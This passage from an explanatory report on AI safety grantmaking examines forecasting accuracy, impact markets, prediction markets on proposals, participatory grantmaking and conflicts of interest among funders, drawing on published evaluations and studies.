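The Brier score also rewards people for telling likely events from unlikely ones. For each forecast, take the probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average of:

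(*p* − *y*)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Suppose three people forecast the same ten projects, of which five succeed.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% for all ten | 5 of 10 succeed | 0.25 |
| Discerning | 80% for five, 20% for the other five | 4 of the first five succeed, 1 of the others | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 95% for the same five, 5% for the others | The same | 0.18 |

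The third forecaster picked the same projects as the second, but the two surprises worsened her score much more because she was so sure. In Chandrashekar and colleagues' test, the markets scored 0.22 and the surveys 0.24. Someone who knew only that 57% of the studies would replicate, and gave each study a 57% chance, would have scored about 0.245.

### How well funders forecast their own grants

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began recording numerical forecasts in 2016. When its staff recommended a grant, they could add predictions such as a 70% chance that the grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) checked the 743 of 2,850 predictions that staff had scored by March 2022.

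The Brier score was 0.217, only modestly better than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%. Prieto attributed this to poor discrimination between likely and unlikely events, since the predictions were fairly well calibrated overall. The figures support this explanation, as miscalibration worsened the score by only about 0.004. The staff's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones improved it by 0.037, the same gain as sorting events into two equal groups, one where 69% happened and one where 31% did, and forecasting those percentages. As with grant reviewers' scores, such a small advantage matters mainly over hundreds of grants.

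One reason may be that staff spent only seconds or minutes on most forecasts. Prieto wasn't sure that spending longer would be worth it, since staff have other work to do.

Events that staff called at least 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight such predictions, so this is weak evidence of overconfidence. Forecasts about the distant future were as accurate as those about the next year or two. Prieto suspected that staff avoided long-range questions that looked too hard.

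The staff also scored their own predictions, which could tempt them to be generous in unclear cases. Hundreds of predictions were due but had not been scored, often because staff were waiting until the grant came up for renewal. Some predictions were partly about the funder itself, such as an 80% chance that it would want to renew a grant, and staff who like a project can help make such a prediction come true.

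*Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) is a newer check by GiveWell, which recommends grants mainly in global health, of its own forecasts. Of the 660 forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023, 198 had results. Its researchers slightly overestimated the chances of events they thought likely and slightly underestimated the chances of events they thought unlikely. For example, events they gave an average chance of 17% happened 25% of the time. GiveWell found that both its researchers and its grantees often underestimated how long things would take. It has since put some of its questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, with $2,250 in prizes for helpful comments from outsiders.

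These checks mostly concern the next few years, while donors care about what happens later. David Rhys-Bernard collected 25,000 forecasts from 1,400 people about the effects of seven randomised experiments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results*, he found that forecasters greatly overestimated how closely short-run results predict long-run ones. Grantmakers who make the same mistake will give too much weight to an early milestone, even one they forecast correctly.

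### Impact markets

An impact market lets people bet on a project by funding it. Investors buy shares, called impact certificates, in the credit for a project's results. If the project turns out well, a charitable funder later buys the certificates, and the investors make a profit. In principle, this leaves the risky early choices to people who are good at them, and the funder only has to judge the results.

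In 2023, the blog Astral Codex Ten and the prediction market company Manifold let investors fund small forecasting projects on a site that became Manifund. The organisers promised to spend at least $20,000 on results. Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects, and five judges assessed the results about six months later.

The judges disagreed a lot, so the organisers based their offers on the median valuation. At those prices, only one project made money for its investor. For that project, Max Morawski, who taught at the University of Maryland, had planned workshops on reasoning and effective altruism for about ten students, but 60 came. His investor had bought the whole project for $300 and received $7,500. The organisers then raised their offers for two other projects they especially liked, so three of the 18 projects made a profit for their investors.

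Astral Codex Ten valued all the results at between $21,125 and $31,125, less than investors had spent. The largest investment was $8,000 in a project to subsidise markets on the betting site Polymarket. Austin Chen pointed out in a comment on the results that $7,400 of it came from a member of the founder's family. That $7,400 was 22% of everything invested in the round. Chen argued that it was more like a founder keeping a share than an investor choosing a project, and that without it investors had spent about $26,000, which looked reasonable. However, he didn't subtract the judges' valuation of the Polymarket project from the value of the results.

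Even without that investment, prices in the round were hard to set. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news site built around prediction markets, because its founder valued it at $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the organisers valued it at $6,000. An ordinary funder could have offered him what the site cost to build. Morawski instead priced his project too low. He sold all of it, so his investor received all the prize money.

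The judges also had to make forecasts, which an impact market is supposed to avoid. Devansh Mehta was still building an impact market for journalism in India when they valued it. Four judges gave it low values, but Marcus Abramovitch valued it at $50,000, more than twice what any other judge gave to all 18 projects combined. He later explained that he saw a 5–10% chance of it being worth over $1 million. A 5% chance of $1 million is worth $50,000 on average, so his figure made sense if he was right about the odds. But the organisers based their $1,000 offer to Mehta on the median valuation, which isn't affected by how far one judge is above the rest. They let him sell later for up to $10,000 instead.

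A reader thought early payouts would draw investors towards projects with quick results. Another suggested that the judges publish their first impressions of each project, so that investors wouldn't waste money on ones the judges didn't want. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, replied that with hundreds of applications, this would take longer than choosing the grants himself. Investors therefore had to guess the judges' tastes, much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculators have to guess those of the next panel.

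Later rounds had similar problems. From late 2023, Manifund ran a round for projects that served Manifold's users, and paid $16,000 to 12 projects. The best projects had received no initial money from investors, so an ordinary prize would have worked just as well. Certificates were also overpriced, perhaps because people who thought a project was overvalued couldn't bet against it unless they already owned a share. In a 2024 round for projects that Astral Codex Ten had declined to fund directly, investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects. To attract more investors, Manifund gave 24 people $500 each to invest. They wrote many thoughtful comments, but some found the scheme extremely confusing.

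Manifund concluded in 2024 that it had not yet found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions. Its more recent account, *What happened to impact markets*, still calls them the best known system for coordinating philanthropy at scale, but says that small trials weren't worth the complication. It suggests that some founders should set up ordinary companies instead of charities, so that funders could buy real shares.

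### AI forecasters

An AI system could forecast the success of every proposal on a platform, including those no human has time to read. DARPA began SCORE with this kind of use in mind. According to The New York Times (2026), a DARPA official wondered whether AI could predict how trustworthy a study was, and SCORE first had to collect enough replications to test this.

Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes how SCORE went on to test predictions by both people and machines. The Center has also completed the second round of a contest to predict replications, partly because it expects AI-written research to overwhelm human reviewers. In a paper accepted in September 2025, Chandrashekar and colleagues thought it was still unclear whether machine-learning models could beat markets and surveys. AI has improved a great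 deal since then, so their view is a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

Astral Codex Ten gave $25,000 in 2025 to a project to improve automated forecasting, and Manifund plans to publish estimates of the impact of AI safety funding, some of them made with Claude. Past grants are a poor test of such systems because a model may already have data on the outcomes. For example, a model with access to news of Resolution's $160 million grant will rate Timaeus highly even if it has no skill at forecasting. A fair test would record forecasts for new proposals from both the model and regrantors, keep them sealed, and compare them once the results are known.

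### Betting on grant proposals

Prediction markets on grant proposals needn't cost much. Dreber and colleagues gave traders about $9,200 in total across two sets of markets, or roughly $210 per study. At that rate, markets on all 144 projects that Manifund funded in 2025 would cost about $30,000. Finding enough traders would be harder, because Dreber's markets averaged 27 traders each and few AI safety projects get that many careful readers.

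A market with few traders is also easy to manipulate. Gordon and colleagues' markets relied on a program that always offers to trade and sets the price by a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule. If *y* is the number of "yes" contracts it has sold and *n* the number of "no" contracts, the price of a "yes" is:

*e*^(*y*/*b*) / (*e*^(*y*/*b*) + *e*^(*n*/*b*))

The organiser chooses *b*, and a larger *b* makes the price harder to move. Suppose *b* is 100 and a project's true chance of success is 50%. An applicant can push the price from 50% to 80% by buying 139 contracts for $92. Those contracts will pay out $69 on average, so the applicant can expect to lose about $22, which is very little to someone seeking a $50,000 grant. Other traders could profit by pushing the price back, but only if they notice. With *b* at 10,000, the applicant's expected loss would be about $2,200, but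 the organiser could lose up to $6,900 on each market.

Contracts also need a clear outcome and a deadline, and grants often have neither. Astral Codex Ten funded a campaign in Seattle for approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. The city council put a rival reform on the ballot, apparently hoping that neither would pass, and the rival won. A contract on whether Seattle would adopt approval voting would have paid nothing, but one on whether it would change its voting system at all would have paid in full. In *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, the blog's author couldn't decide whether the grant had succeeded.

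Even when the outcome is clearly defined, a market price gives only the odds of success. A risky project can be a better grant than a safe one with a modest target, so someone also has to estimate what success would be worth.

The last difficulty is that nobody can settle a bet on a project that never happens. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote their forecasts for grants they were recommending, so the results can't show whether they turned down better proposals. A platform could open a contract on every proposal and return the bets if the project gets no money. But traders would then be estimating how well the project will do if it is funded, and the decision to fund it may itself be evidence that the project is promising.

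Suppose a funder always calls an applicant's former colleagues. Half of applicants get good references, and 80% of those succeed. The funder rejects the other half, who get bad references and would succeed only 40% of the time. Traders who know this will pay 80 cents for the contract before the funder calls. If the funder sees that price and funds the applicant without calling, the chance of success is only 60%.

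Funding some projects by lottery would fix this, because a random choice gives no information about a project's quality. Dreber and colleagues suggested something similar for science, in which people bet on many studies and the organisers replicate a few chosen at random. A grant platform could choose at random among the proposals it finds hardest to decide between, and would also learn how the projects it nearly rejected turn out.

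## Participatory grantmaking: what evaluations have found

Expert panels and prediction markets are meant to give influence to whoever judges projects most accurately. In participatory grantmaking, people affected by the funding help decide who gets it. Supporters think this is fairer, and many also expect better grants, because people who live with a problem know things about it that a foundation's staff do not.

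*Participatory Practices & Grantmaking* (2021), a survey of 148 of the largest US foundations, found that about 83% engaged outsiders directly in some way. But only 11% let grantees make funding decisions, according to *Participatory Grantmaking* (Ang, Abdo and colleagues, 2023). The most common reason for engaging outsiders was a belief that it makes grantmaking more effective (88%). Only 45% mentioned shifting power to the people most affected.

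### Four ways to share a decision

A panel of affected people can run most of a grantmaking process. In Sierra Leone, the Fund for Global Human Rights and its partner Purposeful recruited ten young people to choose which youth groups to fund. *We Set Out to Share Power Through Participatory Grantmaking in Africa* describes how the panel set the criteria and received over 100 applications. With Purposeful's help, the panel shortlisted 25 groups, visited all of them and funded ten. The visits gave the panel evidence that wasn't in the written proposals.

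Members of FundAction, a European fund for activists, submit proposals on a website, discuss them there and vote on which to fund. The fund had 160 members in 2018, according to RIPESS Europe. Four foundations, listed in the European Cultural Foundation's *FundAction*, supply the money. The members who run the process serve for at most two years.

FRIDA, a fund for young feminist groups, has applicants judge each other through a process described in its *Resourcing Connections* (2025). Each open call attracts over 1,000 applications, and staff and advisers first remove the ineligible ones. Each remaining group reads up to 15 anonymous summaries from its region, votes for up to five and gives its reasons. Staff, advisers and departing grantees review the results, and can add a group that got few votes if it comes from a neglected community. UKRI (2026), the UK's public research funder, is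 trying a form of applicant review for research on making AI explainable.

At the Communities IMPACT Diabetes Center in New York, a board of academic researchers and members of community organisations wrote the criteria, reviewed applications, visited applicants and chose the grantees.

### What the evaluators measured

Ang and colleagues searched academic databases and funders' websites and found only six academic papers on participatory grantmaking. They concluded that the evidence neither supports nor disproves the claim that the method is more effective than other ways of distributing money, but still called the method promising. The Paul Ramsay Foundation, an Australian funder that had tried participatory grantmaking, paid for the review, and two of the five authors had helped to run its programme. Because of these ties, their caution about effectiveness is more persuasive than their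 encouragement.

In that programme, Peer-to-Peer, ten organisations rated each other's projects, and the five rated highest each received AUD 150,000. The table compares its evaluation with FRIDA's and with two studies that had a comparison group. Wojcik, Ford and colleagues carried out the first study, and their paper, *Participatory Grantmaking* (2020), also summarises the second, a 2013 study by Johnson.

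| Study | What it measured | Evidence | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRIDA | Trust, inclusion, time | 158 survey responses, 46 interviews | None |
| Peer-to-Peer | Skills, collaboration, relations with the funder | Surveys before and after, interviews, observation | None |
| Wojcik and colleagues | Who got through the first stage | Two selection methods, same proposals | Scoring against voting |
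| Johnson | Who was chosen | Boards' grant decisions | Community against traditional boards |

### Trust, cost and who gets the money

Almost all the groups in FRIDA's evaluation felt very positive about the process, whether or not they had won a grant. They liked learning about each other's work, and many felt taken seriously by people who understood their situation. However, only five of the 46 interviewees were unsuccessful applicants. FRIDA (2025) acknowledges that people who hope for more funding may be reluctant to describe bad experiences. FRIDA's staff didn't do the interviews, but the young activists who did were its own grantees and advisers.

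The process also takes applicants' time. Most of FRIDA's applicants thought the process was worth it, but some found it a burden. If 800 groups each spent five hours reading and voting, that would total 4,000 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Participants in Peer-to-Peer also complained about the time and wanted clearer expectations from the start.

Wojcik and colleagues tested whether the voting method affects small organisations' chances. Two specialists scored 62 short proposals for health-data projects against set criteria. Seventeen colleagues, including some with no expertise in philanthropy, voted on the 54 written proposals by putting stars on the ones they liked. Of the 14 organisations with budgets below $5 million, three advanced under the scoring system and six under the vote. The written proposals were anonymous, so the specialists weren't simply choosing famous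 names.

This is a difference of three organisations. None of the voters represented the communities the projects were meant to help, and voters could see each other's stars, so some may have copied. Sixteen organisations got through under both methods, and about 15 would have done so if the methods had been unrelated. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think either method reliably found the best proposals.

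Johnson's comparison suggests that changing who sits on a board may not by itself do much to change which organisations it funds. Community boards favoured slightly smaller organisations, but otherwise chose much as traditional boards did, preferring older and more financially efficient organisations. Board members with little information about an applicant may rely on the same visible signs of competence whether or not they come from the community.

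### Did participation lead to better projects?

Almost all the organisations in Peer-to-Peer believed it had made them better at tackling disadvantage. But they didn't report significantly changing their own projects because of the other participants' assessments, though they thought others had. The programme's facilitator did see significant changes in some projects by the second workshop, about a year later. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of those changes would have happened anyway.

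The boldest claim about the quality of decisions concerns Village Capital, an investment programme in which entrepreneurs choose which peers to back. In a foreword to Ang and colleagues' review, Jo Taylor and Renee Lim write that ten years of tracking consistently showed these entrepreneurs making better investment decisions than traditional venture capitalists. They give no figures, and they had modelled Peer-to-Peer on Village Capital. Even if they are right, the result may not carry over to charities, because investors can eventually see whether a company makes money, and most charities have no test nearly as clear.

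Porticus' *Understanding the effectiveness of participatory approaches in philanthropy* draws a stronger conclusion than Ang and colleagues, reporting "strong and convincing evidence" in favour of participation. Its examples include FRIDA's applicants, who valued being included, and the Sierra Leone programme, which strengthened youth organisations. These results are worthwhile, but they don't show that a different panel would have chosen worse projects.

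A programme's closure does not necessarily show whether it worked, since a foundation might close it because the projects failed or because its own priorities changed. According to Inside Philanthropy's *This Foundation Ended a Bold, 8-Year Experiment in Participatory Philanthropy*, the Colorado Trust committed $43 million to 27 resident-led teams from 2014, then decided in late 2022 to close the programme after reviewing an evaluation and talking to the people involved.

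A hospital's five-year programme in Boston and neighbouring Chelsea has separate evaluations for its process and its results. Data + Soul's *Evaluation of a community-driven funding process* (2025) covers how well the hospital shared decisions with seven community groups. A second evaluation, planned for 2026, will cover the results of the groups' projects.

Some supporters object to outsiders' measures of success. Candid's *Whose Impact Are We Measuring?* asks who should define impact, and points out that participatory funds often can't afford formal evaluations. If a fund exists to give a community more control over its own affairs, greater control is a result in itself. This argument is weaker for AI safety, because applicants could all feel respected even if the research they chose did nothing to make AI safer.

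### Participatory budgeting and who turns up

In participatory budgeting, residents decide how to spend part of a public budget. *Who Decides Where Money Goes?* (Costanza-Chock, Selvaraj and Romanowska, 2025) shows a crowded neighbourhood assembly in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in the early 1990s. Governments publish their spending, so researchers can check whether public participation changes who benefits. Wojcik and colleagues cite research by Hong and Cho (2018) in which participation led to broader redistribution of public resources in some cases. This is evidence about fairness and doesn't show that the projects were better.

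The result also depends on who votes. Suppose a town has 50,000 adults, of whom 5,000 are keen cyclists. If 20% of the cyclists vote and 2% of everyone else does, the cyclists cast 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, a majority, despite being a tenth of the adults. The people with the strongest feelings about AI, whichever side they are on, could similarly decide an open public vote on AI projects.

Funds can make it easier for others to take part. The Disability Rights Fund pays for sign language interpreters and personal assistants, and regularly rotates its committee members. A fund that wanted a representative panel could also choose people at random and pay them for their time, instead of waiting for volunteers.

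### When voters know the applicants

Ang and colleagues warn that participatory grantmaking moves bias from funders to grantees rather than removing it. Some funds bar reviewers from applying, while others ask them to declare their ties or withdraw. FRIDA doesn't let staff or advisers screen applications from groups they belong to or are closely affiliated with, but they may screen applications from groups whose work they merely know.

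FRIDA's voters are all applicants, so it can't exclude people with an interest in the result. It forbids groups from voting for themselves and hides their names, but some applicants feared that groups who know each other would trade votes. If 15 groups each cast five votes at random among the other 14, each group receives five votes on average. If three of them agree to vote for each other, those three can expect 6.3 votes each and the others 4.7. A group can also help itself by not voting for its strongest rivals.

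Well-connected applicants may have an advantage even without a deal. One trans group in Mexico City applied to FRIDA for several years and never won enough votes, which led people to ask whether it ever could. FRIDA's final review can correct for this, but it also gives staff and advisers back some of the power the vote was meant to share.

In Peer-to-Peer, participants controlled a larger sum. The Paul Ramsay Foundation gave the ten organisations another AUD 1 million to allocate and encouraged them to consider projects outside the group. They spent it on a community of practice for six of the ten. This may have been a good use of the money, but the evaluation ended before they made the decision, so it did not assess the results.

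### Who is affected by AI safety funding?

A grant to a neighbourhood clinic mainly affects the neighbourhood, but an AI catastrophe could affect everyone, including people who haven't been born and so can't sit on a panel.

AI safety researchers are the easiest group to bring together, and they know the work. But they need the money, so a FRIDA-style vote among them would represent grant recipients better than the people the grants are meant to protect. Donors can reasonably claim a say over their own money, but AI doesn't threaten them more than anyone else. In the rounds where a community voted on AI safety projects, such as EA Community Choice and the EA Forum's donation elections, most voters came from one movement, effective altruism.

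Other funders aim to involve a wider public. In September 2026, Humanity AI (2026), a $500 million initiative whose founding partners are ten US foundations, announced a $10 million call for "community-led" projects. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) defines these as projects in which the people most affected by the technology set the goals and drive the work. It particularly invites workers, students, teachers and artists to apply for between $75,000 and $1 million. However, the announcement doesn't promise communities any role in choosing which projects receive grants.

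Applicants might still get a say in which projects Humanity AI funds. Lever for Change, which hosts the application form, has run competitions in which five other applicants score each proposal before experts see it, according to its guidance for reviewers. If Humanity AI does the same, it would share the choice with applicants but not with the communities as a whole. The call also excludes projects that are mainly research and don't advance community leadership, which rules out most technical AI safety work.

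OpenAI consulted the public before setting up its $50 million *People First AI Fund* for nonprofits. The fund reflects listening sessions with more than 500 people and 100 organisations, whose views were only advisory.

### Public values and technical judgement

Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* rejects the idea that AI is too complex for ordinary people to understand or shape, and argues that the communities most affected should have the greatest say. Including them could also improve decisions, because the few professional AI safety grantmakers probably make some of the same mistakes as one another. For example, a teacher might know that a proposed safeguard would never work in a classroom, when nobody on a technical panel had considered that problem. Camden Giving, a participatory fund in London, likewise argues that residents have knowledge that is hard to capture through ordinary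 grantmaking.

But outsiders can correct experts' mistakes only on questions they know something about, and few teachers know how neural networks work. Ang and colleagues point out that grantmakers must judge whether a project is feasible and whether the organisation can carry it out. Peer-to-Peer limited the risk of uninformed judgments by inviting only organisations that had attended a one-day class on solving complex problems, and the foundation chose the ten finalists itself.

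Many of FRIDA's applicants wanted staff and advisers to review the results of the vote, even though the applicants know their own field well. Some advisers worried that the best-written applications were winning. This would be a bigger problem if voters couldn't check a proposal's technical claims. Some applicants also left out details for their own safety, and one thought it had lost a grant as a result. AI safety researchers with sensitive projects would face a similar choice if a large public panel reviewed their proposals.

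One solution is for members of the public to help decide questions that depend partly on values, such as how much to spend on job losses and how much on catastrophic risks, or what dangers a research project may impose on others. Technical training doesn't give anyone a greater right to answer these questions. Specialists could then judge which proposals are likely to work.

Another approach is to divide the process into stages. In the MacArthur Foundation's 100&Change competition, applicants first narrow the field to at most 500 applications through a participatory review. An expert panel then ranks these, and the foundation's board chooses the finalists and the winner. Applicants therefore do the rough sorting, on which reviewers tend to agree most, and experts make the finer distinctions. A mixed board like the diabetes centre's would let community members question the specialists before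 either group had made up its mind.

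## Conflicts of interest among people who comment, vote and fund

A conflict of interest is a personal, financial or professional tie that could bias someone's judgement of a project. For example, Evan Hubinger could judge Timaeus early because he had mentored one of its founders. Such a tie gives a funder information but can also make them too generous, and outsiders can't tell from the grant which effect was stronger. Having a conflict of interest isn't misconduct, and in a field with a few dozen full-time grantmakers, many of the people best placed to judge a project will have ties to the people behind it.

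### The ties that arise in a small field

Some ties are personal. One funder on Manifund recommended $1,500 for an experiment with AI-run companies, and disclosed that the applicant was a former close colleague and housemate. The sum was small, but the funder chose it to bring the project to its funding minimum, which would release everyone else's pledges.

Other conflicts come from working relationships. Four regrantors together gave $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, and two of them work at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Larsen gave $10,000 and disclosed that Lightcone had contracted with his employer on the scenario and was still doing so. Lauren Mangla, the AI Futures Project's chief operating officer, gave $50,000, half of her regranting budget. She wrote on Manifund that working with Lightcone had made her think more positively of it, which "likely influenced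 my decision". Both said that their grants were not payment for services and that Lightcone has trouble getting money from the usual funders.

Mangla's note is unusually helpful because she tells readers which way the tie probably swayed her. Larsen also wrote "No COIs" under a grant to another project, AI Digest. That is more informative than not mentioning conflicts of interest, which could mean that a regrantor never considered them.

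Funders can also be customers of the projects they fund. On Manifund's *Lightcone Infrastructure* page, Austin Chen mentioned past collaborations with Lightcone and gave it $5,000. He based the sum on what its forum and venue were worth to him, about $200 a month for two years. Another donor asked him to make clear that the money was his own, not Manifund's. Chen replied that his account mixed a $50,000 regranting budget with donations he had earned at his previous company. Readers have reason to care about the source because a budget from someone else comes with a purpose, whereas people can give away their own money for any reason.

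Unlike most other funders, mentors have seen the applicant work. Neel Nanda, for example, finds some of his grants through the early-career researchers he mentors. But a mentor also looks good when a former student succeeds. Former grantees may also feel loyal to the people who funded them. *Manifund 2025 Regrants* reports that many of that year's regrantors, including Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, started out as grantees, which Manifund counts as a benefit of the programme.

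People who depend on the same foundation may hesitate to contradict it. EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, separated from Open Philanthropy partly in the hope that people would be more willing to disagree with the larger funder. According to *EA Funds organisational update*, two EA Funds chairs would step down, and EA Funds was unlikely to let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy.

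Several regrantors work for AI companies, including Nanda at Google DeepMind and Hubinger and Ethan Perez at Anthropic. They may know better than anyone which safety research a company could use. However, some applicants want to regulate, test or criticise those companies, and employees often own shares in their employer. A grant that favoured an employer would be public on Manifund, but there would be no record of a refusal made for the same reason.

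Platforms and evaluators can also earn a share of the money they move. Manifund has taken 5% of donations, and Lightcone Commons splits a 5% fee with its evaluators. These fees reward moving more money, though they don't favour one applicant over another seeking the same amount.

### Lightcone's several roles

Lightcone Infrastructure operates Lightcone Commons and raises money for its own work on Manifund. Its chief executive, Oliver Habryka, is one of the evaluators on Lightcone Commons and picks the others, except those whom funders bring with them. Lightcone Infrastructure's staff give each application its first star ratings. Among the other evaluators, Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Caleb Parikh heads the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, both of which planned to give money in the first round.

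None of this shows that anyone has favoured their own organisation, and funders can ignore an evaluator whose ties worry them. But in *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka placed no restrictions on which organisations evaluators may recommend, and set no rule for those with ties to an applicant. He did address one financial conflict, suggesting that if a funder follows the advice of an evaluator it already employs, the evaluator's 2% fee should go to the employer or be waived.

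Lightcone dealt with another conflict of interest over fees in 2026, when the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, including Habryka, decided to close it and planned to distribute much of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Lightcone agreed to waive its fees on this money to avoid any perception of a conflict. The waiver would be worth about $100,000 on the roughly $2 million that the fund had planned to give in the first round.

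A reader welcomed the waiver but said that bias in who gets the grants matters more, since many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader thought this was inevitable, and acceptable as long as people recognised it.

### What the written rules require

Manifund's permissive rules let regrantors fund even their own projects, though its staff look at these more closely before paying. To manage conflicts of interest, Manifund relies mainly on publishing every grant, asking regrantors about conflicts on a form, and its right to veto grants. Grantees also sign an agreement not to use the money for improper private benefit, according to *Process for selecting grantees* by Manifold for Charity (Manifund's legal name). The agreement forbids people from enriching themselves at the charity's expense, but not from funding a friend's lawful project.

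In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2021 round, recommenders read the list of applicants, declared their conflicts of interest, and voted on each conflict. Anyone with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not join the rest of the discussion or fund the project. Excluding a recommender hurts an applicant less than it would on an ordinary committee, because any other recommender who likes the project can still fund it.

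The Long-Term Future Fund's later internal rules on conflicts of interest were stricter about voting than an early draft, but required less public disclosure. The draft required managers to withdraw only for close relatives and for romantic partners, including those from the past year, while a separate rule kept managers from proposing grants to their own employers. A manager could vote on a housemate's application if the fund made the tie public. Under the later rules, managers by default withdrew from discussing or voting on applications from close friends, housemates and close colleagues, though they could still give information as a referee would. They had to tell the chair about a conflict, but not the public. When nobody else could judge an application, the managers would first try to pass it to another good funder, but they preferred a conflicted evaluation to none.

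Open Philanthropy asked for the most paperwork. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, as of 2025, required grant investigators to update a list of their relationships and financial interests at least once a year. The list covered relatives, partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and mentees. The legal team then decided whether a tie called for withdrawal, an independent reviewer, or disclosure to the people approving the grant. The policy also counted impact certificates and some bets as investments. Few AI safety platforms need such a rule yet, but more would if reviewers could bet on the projects they review.

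Of these rules, only the Long-Term Future Fund's early draft deals explicitly with rivals, suggesting that managers consider disclosing them. Project Catalyst, the community funding programme of the cryptocurrency Cardano, also has an explicit rule. Its *Conflict of Interest* bars reviewers from judging any proposal in a category where they have submitted or advised on a proposal themselves.

| Funder | Who learns of the tie | What the connected person may do |
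|---|---|---|
| Manifund | The public, if the regrantor mentions it | Fund the project |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (2021) | The other recommenders | Answer questions |
| Long-Term Future Fund (later rules) | The fund's chair | Give information, but usually not vote |
| Open Philanthropy (2025) | Managers and lawyers | Depends on how serious the tie is |
| Project Catalyst | No disclosure rule stated | Not review the proposal |

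Grantmaking.ai does not appear to have published a rule on conflicts of interest. Its first three reviewers fund widely in the field, so they are likely to know many of the applicants.

Strict rules on conflicts of interest can leave good projects unfunded. Astral Codex Ten told rejected applicants in 2025 that some great ideas had gone without money because of "complicated conflicts of interest". Any precise rule also misses ties that fall just short of its definition of a conflict. Zvi Mowshowitz listed getting to know insiders among the things that helped applicants in 2021, but specified that the tie should stop short of a clear conflict.

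### Do connected applicants score higher?

The best-known evidence of favouritism in grant review is *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (1997), in which Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold examined 114 fellowship applications to the Swedish Medical Research Council. The council released the reviewers' scores only after a court ordered it to. Among applicants with similar publication records, those with a tie to a committee member scored 0.22 points higher for scientific competence, on a scale from 0 to 4. This advantage was about as large as the one men had over women, and was equivalent to roughly three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science*.

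The council barred committee members from scoring applicants they had ties to. The extra points came from the other members, who were more generous to people connected to their colleagues. Recusal may therefore achieve little if the remaining members know whose associate they are judging. In the S-process, a recommender might similarly fund a colleague's favourite project out of goodwill, or might simply think it is a good project.

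Sandström and Hällsten (2008) studied newer applications to Swedish medical research funders in *Persistent nepotism in peer-review*. Women now scored about 10% higher than comparable men, but applicants with a tie to a reviewer still had an advantage of about 15%.

These two studies can't prove that the connected applicants deserved lower scores. Publication records are incomplete, and a committee may have known that an applicant was better than their list of papers suggested. To tell whether a committee was showing favouritism or using what it knew, a researcher has to find out how good the projects were.

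### When the biased person knows more

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), by Danielle Li, examines reviewers' ties to applicants across nearly 100,000 NIH applications. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had recently cited the applicant's work. Permanent members of a review committee have more influence than temporary ones, so she compared applicants who had the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent members among them. She estimated the quality of both funded and rejected applications from closely related papers that the applicants published soon afterwards.

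For applications of the same quality, each additional close permanent member raised the chance of funding by about 2%. But close reviewers were also better at recognising quality. The correlation between an application's quality and the committee's verdict was about 30% higher when reviewers worked in the applicant's area. The extra knowledge slightly outweighed the bias, and Li estimated that excluding close reviewers would have lowered the quality of the funded research by 2–3%, measured by publications and citations.

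Li's finding supports letting specialists judge work in their own area, even when they would like that area to grow. It is weaker evidence about friends and housemates, because Li measured intellectual closeness and the NIH already excluded reviewers with more direct ties to an applicant.

Whether a friend should decide on an application depends on how much more the friend knows and how much they favour the applicant. Suppose 200 applicants each have a friend who could fund them, and half of the projects are good. A stranger judges 70% of projects correctly and a friend 85%, but the friend also funds some projects they think are bad.

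| Who decides | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| A friend with no bias | 85 | 15 | 85% |
| A friend who funds 20% of projects they think are bad | 88 | 32 | 73% |
| A friend who funds 40% of them | 91 | 49 | 65% |
| The same friend, if a stranger also approves | 64 | 15 | 81% |

The friend picks a better set of projects than the stranger unless the friend funds more than about 27% of the projects they think are bad. Requiring a stranger's approval as well removes most of the bad projects, even when the friend is heavily biased, but it also removes many good ones. The last row assumes that the stranger doesn't copy the friend.

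The Long-Term Future Fund's managers had much the same argument about their early draft. The manager who wrote it opposed making people withdraw more often because usually only one or two managers knew enough to assess a project, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. The team could spend no more than an hour together on each grant, too little time for a manager who had withdrawn to pass on everything they knew. Strict rules would also punish applicants for having worked with a grantmaker.

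Critics replied that a manager who withdrew from a decision could still supply the facts, and that the other managers would then have to look into the project properly. This works well for knowledge that is easy to pass on, such as whether an applicant finished their last project, but less well for a mentor's sense of how a researcher thinks.

### What disclosure does

Disclosing a conflict of interest lets a knowledgeable person keep deciding or advising, but leaves everyone else to allow for possible bias, which people do badly. For *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and received advice from another student who had examined it up close. Some advisers were paid more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. The table gives rounded averages.

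| Adviser earns more if the estimate is | Advice | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | $16 | $14 |
| High, and the estimator doesn't know this | $20 | $17 |
| High, and the estimator knows this | $24 | $18 |

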